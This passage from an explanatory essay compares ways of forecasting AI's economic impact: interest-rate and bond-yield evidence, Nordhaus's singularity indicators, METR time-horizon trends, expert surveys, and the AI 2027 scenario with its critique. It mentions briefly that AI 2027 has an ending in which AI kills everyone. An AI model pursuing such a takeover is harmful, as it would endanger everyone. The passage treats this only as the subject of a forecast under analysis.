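where $r$ is the real interest rate (the rate after subtracting inflation), $\rho$ is people's impatience, $g$ is the expected growth of consumption, and $\gamma$ is the same curvature as in Jones's model of extinction risk. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them a higher return. With $\rho=1\%$, $\gamma=1$ and growth of 2%, the real rate is 3%. If people come to expect 5% growth, it rises to 6%. With $\gamma=2$, the same change raises it from 5% to 11%.

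The relation between growth and interest rates is important only if one expects AI to raise growth by at least a percentage point or so. The Congressional Budget Office's forecast of 0.1 points of extra growth a year would add only 0.1 to 0.2 points to the real interest rate, which no central bank would notice among the other influences on rates.

The second argument is about inflation, so comparing the two requires a rule for how a central bank responds to it. Under a common rule of thumb, named after the economist John Taylor, the bank raises its rate one for one with the economy's normal real rate and by 1.5 points for each point of inflation. Suppose AI adds $\Delta g$ points to expected growth, and each extra point of growth lowers inflation by $p$ points. The bank's rate should then change by

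$$(\gamma-1.5\,p)\,\Delta g.$$

If $\gamma=1$ and inflation falls by one point for each point of growth, the bank should cut its rate by half a point for each point of growth. If inflation falls by only half a point, the bank should raise its rate by a quarter of a point for each point of growth. With $\gamma=2$, it should raise its rate in both cases. Anyone arguing for cuts therefore has to believe that $p$ is greater than two-thirds of $\gamma$. A larger $\Delta g$ makes the rate change bigger but doesn't affect its direction, so believing that AI will be very productive isn't enough to justify a cut.

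AI is a reason to keep rates low only until inflation is back at the bank's target, whereas the real rate stays higher for as long as people expect faster growth. Inflation could instead rise first. Households that expect to be richer may spend more now, and companies are already borrowing to build data centres. Both add to demand before AI has made many goods cheaper. Investment at the level that is optimal in GATE, nearly a quarter of world output, would push rates up strongly.

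The relation has a well-known weakness. As Trammell explains, people seem to have a high $\gamma$ when they choose between safe and risky investments, but a low one when they decide how much to save. His account of new goods offers a possible reason. If the range of goods grows at a rate $n$, an extra dollar keeps more of its value in the future because there are more things to spend it on. The relation becomes

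$$r=\rho+\gamma\,(g-n).$$

With $\rho=1\%$, $\gamma=3$, $g=2\%$ and $n=1\%$, the real rate is 4%. An economist who ignored new goods would infer from that rate that $\gamma$ was only 1.5. If AI then raised both $g$ and $n$ by three points, the real rate wouldn't change. New goods could therefore let growth rise without raising interest rates, just as they could let people grow richer without becoming more cautious, though Trammell doesn't claim that they fully explain the puzzle.

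The other cases affect interest rates too. If people thought AI carried a 1% yearly risk of killing them, they would have less reason to save, and the real rate would rise by about one percentage point. If income moved to families that reinvest 80% of it, as Trammell and Patel expect, there would be more savings to lend and the rate would fall. The simple relation leaves out both effects, so a central bank shouldn't use it to set a specific rate.

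Still, this may be the case where a little mathematics helps most. The verbal claims "AI raises growth" and "AI lowers prices" can both be true, and listeners may choose whichever supports the interest rate they already wanted. One line of algebra shows what each side has to believe about $p$ and $\gamma$, both of which economists can estimate from past data, though not very precisely.

A central bank can also correct its mistakes, because it can change its rate at the next meeting if inflation surprises it. A finance ministry that borrows for 30 years can't revise that decision. If it expects growth to push rates up, it should borrow more at today's long-term rates, and if it expects rates to fall, it should borrow for shorter periods and refinance later. A forecast of long-run growth is therefore more useful to the ministry than to the bank.

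## How formal models compare with trend lines, surveys and written scenarios

A finance ministry can forecast long-run growth without a growth model by extending a trend in AI capabilities, asking experts, looking at what investors pay for long-term bonds, or planning around a written scenario. To choose between these methods and a growth model, it needs to know how well each has performed. Economists have already tried to check the growth models against data.

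### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2015) looked for signs that would appear before explosive growth did. He argued that whether such growth happens depends on how easily information can replace labour, energy, materials and other ordinary inputs. If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, firms and households shift towards information as it gets cheaper, and growth speeds up. If it is below 1, better computing eventually stops mattering, because consumers "cannot eat the electronic output" of their phones.

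He derived seven signs of an approaching singularity and checked them against US data.

| Sign | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards industries with fast productivity growth | No such shift | Negative |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It had slowed | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by about 0.47 points a year on the latest trend | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper, relative to wages, at an increasing rate | Down 1.4% a year in 1960–1990, but only 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Negative |
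| Capital grows faster than output | Slightly slower | Negative |
| Information makes up more of the capital stock | Software rose from 0.7% in 1990 to 1.6% in 2012 | Positive |
| Wages grow faster | Up 2.3% a year in private business in 1960–1990, but 1.5% in 2000–2013 | Negative |

The two positive indicators were changing slowly. In Nordhaus's model, growth takes off once capital's share passes 80%. If the share kept rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, that would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to become large enough. The journal version, Nordhaus (2021), also concluded that the singularity is not near.

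The date is weaker evidence than the table because Nordhaus extended a straight line, while the hypothesis he was testing is that such trends accelerate. Capital's share still had to rise by about 40 percentage points, which would take 85 years on the straight line. If the yearly rise doubled every five years, it would take 18.

Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, objected that official statistics miss much of what technology companies produce. Nordhaus replied that consumers' purchases of information technology were only about 2.5% of GDP, so even an error of ten points a year in measuring the sector's productivity growth would hardly matter. The 2015 draft puts the effect at 0.025 points a year, but 10% of 2.5% is 0.25 points, which is more than three times Acemoglu's whole estimate for AI.

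### Trammell's update

Trammell told Epoch AI that he admires the method but worries that the signs come late. He compared it to forecasting the weather by looking out of the window to see whether it is raining. The delay would be longest if AI first sped up its own development inside a few companies and reached the rest of the economy afterwards.

He now helps run a monthly version, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, with Erik Brynjolfsson and Connacher Murphy. They kept productivity growth, capital's share and information's share of capital from Nordhaus's signs, but dropped the ratio of capital to output because it could move either way. The ratio could rise while companies built a lot of equipment that didn't yet raise output much, then fall once machines could do most of the work and each unit of capital produced more. Nordhaus's negative result on that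 test is therefore weak evidence.

The team added energy use, interest rates and Trammell's measure of the owners' share in a product's whole supply chain, called the network-adjusted capital share. Let $k_i$ be the share of industry $i$'s revenue that goes directly to its owners, and $a_{ij}$ the share it spends on supplies from industry $j$. The network-adjusted share is then

$$\kappa_i=k_i+\sum_j a_{ij}\,\kappa_j.$$

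Suppose a chip factory has no employees, keeps 70% of its revenue for its owners and pays 30% to suppliers. If half of what the suppliers receive eventually goes to owners too, owners' total share of the chip revenue is $0.7+0.3\times0.5$, or 85%. The factory still depends on people elsewhere, which a count of its robots would not show. Trammell hopes that measuring the owners' share will give earlier warning than national totals, because chip production might be automated before everything else is.

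In July 2026 the lab rated two of its twelve indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral. Capital's share of income was one of the two rated strong. Growth in output and productivity was rated neutral, as were both network-adjusted shares. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

The team rates each indicator by simulating what would have happened if its earlier trend had stopped in 2010. A value in the top 5% of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one in the next 15% as mild. With no change, two or three of the twelve indicators would reach one of these grades by chance. Six did, but the continuation of an old trend counts as evidence under this method, and both of the strong indicators were already rising before ChatGPT existed. They may point to a long shift towards capital, but they don't show that AI changed the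 speed of that shift.

Even good statistics can mislead people who have the wrong theory. Trammell gives the example of the Physiocrats, eighteenth-century French economists who drew up the first tables of what industries buy from one another. Many believed real wealth came only from land, so they saw the first signs of industrialisation as a mistake and wanted people to return to the countryside. Trammell thinks they would have done better to watch Britain. He thinks his own American figures could similarly miss automation that is further along in Japan.

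### What bond prices reveal

Investors in 30-year bonds have money at stake on what the world will be like in 30 years. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use long-term real interest rates to test whether markets expect transformative AI. These rates should rise whether people expect AI to make them rich or to kill them, since either belief reduces saving. Data on inflation-linked bonds from four countries and inflation forecasts from 89 countries suggest that real rates tend to be higher when people expect faster growth.

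In an earlier blog post, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong.

The test works much better for some beliefs than for others. Suppose there is a chance $P$ that, before a bond matures in $T$ years, AI either kills everyone or makes goods so abundant that money stops mattering. The bond is worthless to its owner in both cases, so its price falls by the share $P$ and its yearly yield rises by about

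$$\frac{-\ln(1-P)}{T}.$$

| Chance before the bond matures | Rise in the yield of a 10-year bond | Rise in the yield of a 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

Investors as a group clearly don't think there is an even chance of such an outcome within ten years, because that belief would raise interest rates by seven percentage points, which would be impossible to miss. But belief in a 10% chance within 30 years would add less than half a point, which could easily be hidden by other influences on rates. Estimates of the natural real rate, the short-term rate at which the economy settles, have risen by about one point since 2020. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, studied how markets moved when news arrived and found that news about AI doesn't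 explain the increase.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, examined 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 when companies released new AI models. Yields on US government bonds fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average, whereas Chow and colleagues' argument implies that exciting news should raise them. At the time, Andrews and Farboodi thought the releases might have made investors more pessimistic about growth.

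The newer version, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), covers 30 release dates up to December 2025. Yields again fell and stayed lower for about six weeks. It also checks whether users of the forecasting site Metaculus brought forward their predicted date for general AI around each release. Most of the fall in yields came around the releases where they did, so yields fell most when the news about AI progress was good.

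In a simple model of investors, the average release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. If these effects accumulate, thirty releases would have cut the yearly chance by almost three points, so investors must have started with a chance of about 3% a year. That belief alone would have added three points to real yields, but real yields were below 2% in late 2022, so either yields recover between releases or the model is wrong.

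Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations. Good news about AI might move wealth towards shareholders, so that the households who buy safe bonds expect to consume less, or it might enrich people who save most of their income. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Howard Kung, James Paron and other economists also question the pessimistic reading. Their work suggests that AI could improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell after releases of closed models but rose after releases of models that anyone can download.

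Theory doesn't settle whether expected AI progress raises or lowers interest rates either. Maresca (2025) models households that compete for wealth before transformative AI arrives, and finds that interest rates could rise well before any breakthrough. In a 2026 paper that Andrews and Farboodi cite, Maresca shows how good news about AI could instead lower yields. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. In Trammell's account, growth that brings enough new kinds of goods needn't raise rates.

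The bond test is therefore good at showing that investors don't confidently expect an imminent transformation, but it can't show that they are right. Since 2023, economists have also found so many reasons for yields to rise or fall that a ministry can learn very little from small changes.

### What growth data can decide

Growth statistics are easier to interpret, but most of them arrive too slowly to help. If AI adds $d$ points a year to productivity growth, and growth normally varies by about one point from year to year, the number of years needed to see the effect clearly is roughly

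$$\left(\frac{2}{d}\right)^2.$$

The same formula gives the time needed to tell two forecasts apart, with $d$ as the difference between them.

| Comparison | Difference | Years of data needed |
|---|---|---|
| GATE's 23% growth in 2027 and ordinary growth of 3% | 20 points | 1 |
| Aghion and Bunel's estimate and no effect | 0.68 points | about 9 |
| Aghion and Bunel's estimate and Acemoglu's | 0.61 points | about 11 |
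| Acemoglu's estimate and no effect | 0.07 points | about 800 |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that economists know how fast productivity would have grown without AI. The neutral readings of July 2026 therefore fit Aghion and Bunel's estimate nearly as well as Acemoglu's. The decade both estimates describe would be over before the data could distinguish them. National statistics can't refute a forecast of such a small effect, so the forecast deserves little credit for being consistent with them.

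GATE is easier to refute in principle. But its forecast of 23% growth in 2027 depends on a planner who invests \$25 trillion in AI in 2025. If growth turns out to be 3%, a defender could answer that this investment was never made. A fairer test would put actual spending into the model and compare its predicted growth with actual growth.

Investment can also serve as a forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats the more than \$300 billion a year that large technology companies were spending on AI infrastructure as an implicit bet on transformative AI. The review adds that companies may spend because they fear falling behind a rival or have few other attractive investments, so their spending exaggerates their confidence.

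### Trend lines

Nordhaus's paper also contains a trend forecast whose date has passed. He projected from growth of 82% a year that the fastest supercomputer would reach $10^{18}$ operations a second, one estimate of the human brain's capacity, by 2017. A machine passed that mark in 2022. The trend was nearly right, but Nordhaus had started from a speed ten times too high. With the correct figure for 2015, the same growth rate gives 2021.

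This is trend extrapolation at its best, because the forecaster measures one quantity, assumes little, and can find a mistake by checking a single number. But the economy changed little when the supercomputer reached the brain's supposed speed. Nordhaus had warned that speed doesn't easily translate into intelligence, and he couldn't work out from the trend what would.

METR's time horizons come closer to what people want to know. To measure them, METR times skilled people on tasks and has AI models attempt the same ones. When METR first published the trend in March 2025, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, it doubled 7.7 times in 35 months, or about once every four and a half months.

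A month of full-time work, about 167 hours, is 3.8 doublings beyond Opus 4.6's twelve hours. If the trend continues, a model would reach that length in about May 2028 at the slower rate and about August 2027 at the faster rate. For a planner, this nine-month gap is small compared with the differences between growth models.

The forecast is limited because it is based mostly on software tasks and a 50% success rate, which is too low for many jobs. METR is also running out of tasks long enough to test models. Few take a person much longer than a working day, so when a model completes nearly all of them, METR can give only a rough lower limit on the length of task the model can do. Extending the trend would then depend more on the curve METR fits than on its observations. New tests that take experts weeks are slow and expensive to build, partly because METR has to pay people to do them first.

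Trammell has suggested looking for other scales, such as years of work experience. Wages rise steeply with age, which suggests that experience is valuable, so AI might first replace recent graduates and then people with a few years of practice. Forecasters could extend that pattern if it appeared in employment data, though he stresses that he isn't claiming it has appeared.

### Asking experts

Surveys can cover questions for which nobody has a trend or a model, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. The survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites on extinction risk also included two questions about automation. The median answer for when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, while the median for automating every occupation was 2116, 69 years later. A finance ministry could take either date from the same group of experts,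 depending on which question it used.

Survey results also depend on the respondents' profession and the answers they can choose from. Chow and colleagues describe a survey by Korinek and co-authors in which the median AI researcher expected human-level machine intelligence before 2050 and the median economist expected it after 2070. In another survey, 64% of European economists said that AI would raise world growth to between 4 and 6% over the next decade. But the only other option most of them would consider was "unchanged", and many commented that they expected a smaller rise than the one they had ticked, so the percentages alone make economists seem far more optimistic than they were.

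A 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute provides a clear test of expert judgement on AI. The Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests, to estimate the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts put it at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025.

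Events with a chance of 8.6% do happen, so one surprise doesn't discredit either group. But both groups also underestimated progress on several other AI tests in the same tournament, and the superforecasters, who had the best general record, did worse than the specialists. They do well partly by starting from how often similar things have happened, which is a poor guide when progress speeds up. Underestimating progress on mathematics tests doesn't prove that forecasts of economic growth are too low, because a model can win a medal years before firms reorganise around it.

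### AI 2027 and its equations

The best-known written scenario is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. It describes month by month how AI companies automate their own research, and has two endings, one in which AI kills everyone and one in which developers slow down in time to prevent this. It also includes rivalry with China, theft of model weights and arguments inside the government, none of which appears in any growth model covered here.

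AI 2027 gives dates for its predictions, so readers can check them. In early 2026 Kokotajlo and his co-authors compared the predictions for 2025 with what happened, and judged that measurable progress had been about two-thirds as fast as the scenario described. People who build growth models rarely publish such a check. Because of the scenario's title, people often took 2027 for its central forecast, but Kokotajlo's own median at the time was 2028.

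Behind the story was a forecast of when AI would outperform the best human programmers. As Anson Ho of Epoch AI has noted, it used METR's time horizons. In one version, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $D$ months, infinitely many doublings then take

$$D+0.9D+0.9^2D+\dots=10D.$$

With $D$ at 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at an hour or a second.

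| Each doubling is shorter by | Time for a thousandfold increase | Time until the horizon is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 months | never |
| 5% | 36 months | 90 months |
| 10% | 29 months | 45 months |

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal criticised this curve, arguing that there was little evidence for the 10%, that the curve largely determined the result, and that the simulations and probability charts made a guess look precise. The forecasters accepted some of the criticisms and changed the model. They kept an accelerating curve as one possibility, arguing that an AI able to do a year-long project should need few new skills for a two-year one. They also argued that a rough model is better than an unaided guess.

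In December 2025 they published a new model that put the automation of programming a few years later, mainly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before then.

Titotal was right about the curve, which has the same weakness as GATE's automation curve. Past horizons fit a constant doubling time about as well as a slightly shrinking one, so choosing between them is a judgement. He could show that this was the story's weakest assumption only because the equations and code were public. If only the story had been published, critics could have called it implausible but could not have found the number responsible. But the equations did harm when readers took the charts as independent support for the story.

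### Choosing between the methods

| Method | How explicit the assumptions are | Time to update | When data can test it | Handling of unprecedented change | Common misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth model | Very, in equations | Months or years | Within a year for explosive growth, decades for small effects | Economists can derive it, from assumptions nobody has tested | People quote a number without its conditions |
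| Bond prices | Hidden, and reading them requires a model | Daily | Often, but theory allows either result | Only if investors expect it | People credit AI with a move that has many causes |
| Trend line | Few and visible | Days, if suitable tests exist | Within months | Poor, unless the trend continues through it | People extend it beyond what the tests measure |
| Survey | Mostly hidden | Weeks or months | Within a few years for specific questions | Limited by what respondents can imagine | People quote a median without the question |
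| Written scenario | Partly stated, in prose | Months | Within months, if it has dates | Authors can include politics and accidents | People take one vivid story for a forecast |

A ministry can match the method to its question. METR's trend line is more useful than any growth model for predicting how capable AI will be next year, because it has fewer untested assumptions and METR can correct it quickly. A written scenario is more useful for exploring how officials might behave in a crisis. Neither method can be used to estimate what happens to tax revenue when AI does half of all office work. The ministry needs a growth model for that, or at least some arithmetic about wages, prices and profits.

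In practice, researchers combine these methods. METR is best known for its trend line, but two of its researchers helped build the economic model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* because they couldn't tell from a line through past results whether progress was about to speed up. They also study whether slower growth in training compute could hold progress back. Andrews and Farboodi needed Metaculus forecasts to sort good news from bad, and a model of investors to interpret the bond yields.

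GATE also depends on a trend line. It requires a 200-fold increase in training before new automation begins, which would take a little under five years at the growth rate Erdil and colleagues took from recent years. If training grew by half as many powers of ten each year, it would take more than nine years. Improving GATE's economics would not help a reader determine which growth rate is right.

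Agreement between forecasts is also weaker evidence when they share inputs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds it notable that different methods point in the same direction, and cites an independent European assessment that general AI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. But that assessment reviewed the same evidence. If a survey respondent, a scenario writer and a modeller have all looked at METR's chart, a mistake in the chart would shift all three forecasts in the same direction. A ministry that wants an independent check on METR's trend would learn more from a randomised trial of how much AI speeds up its own staff than from another forecast based on the same trend.
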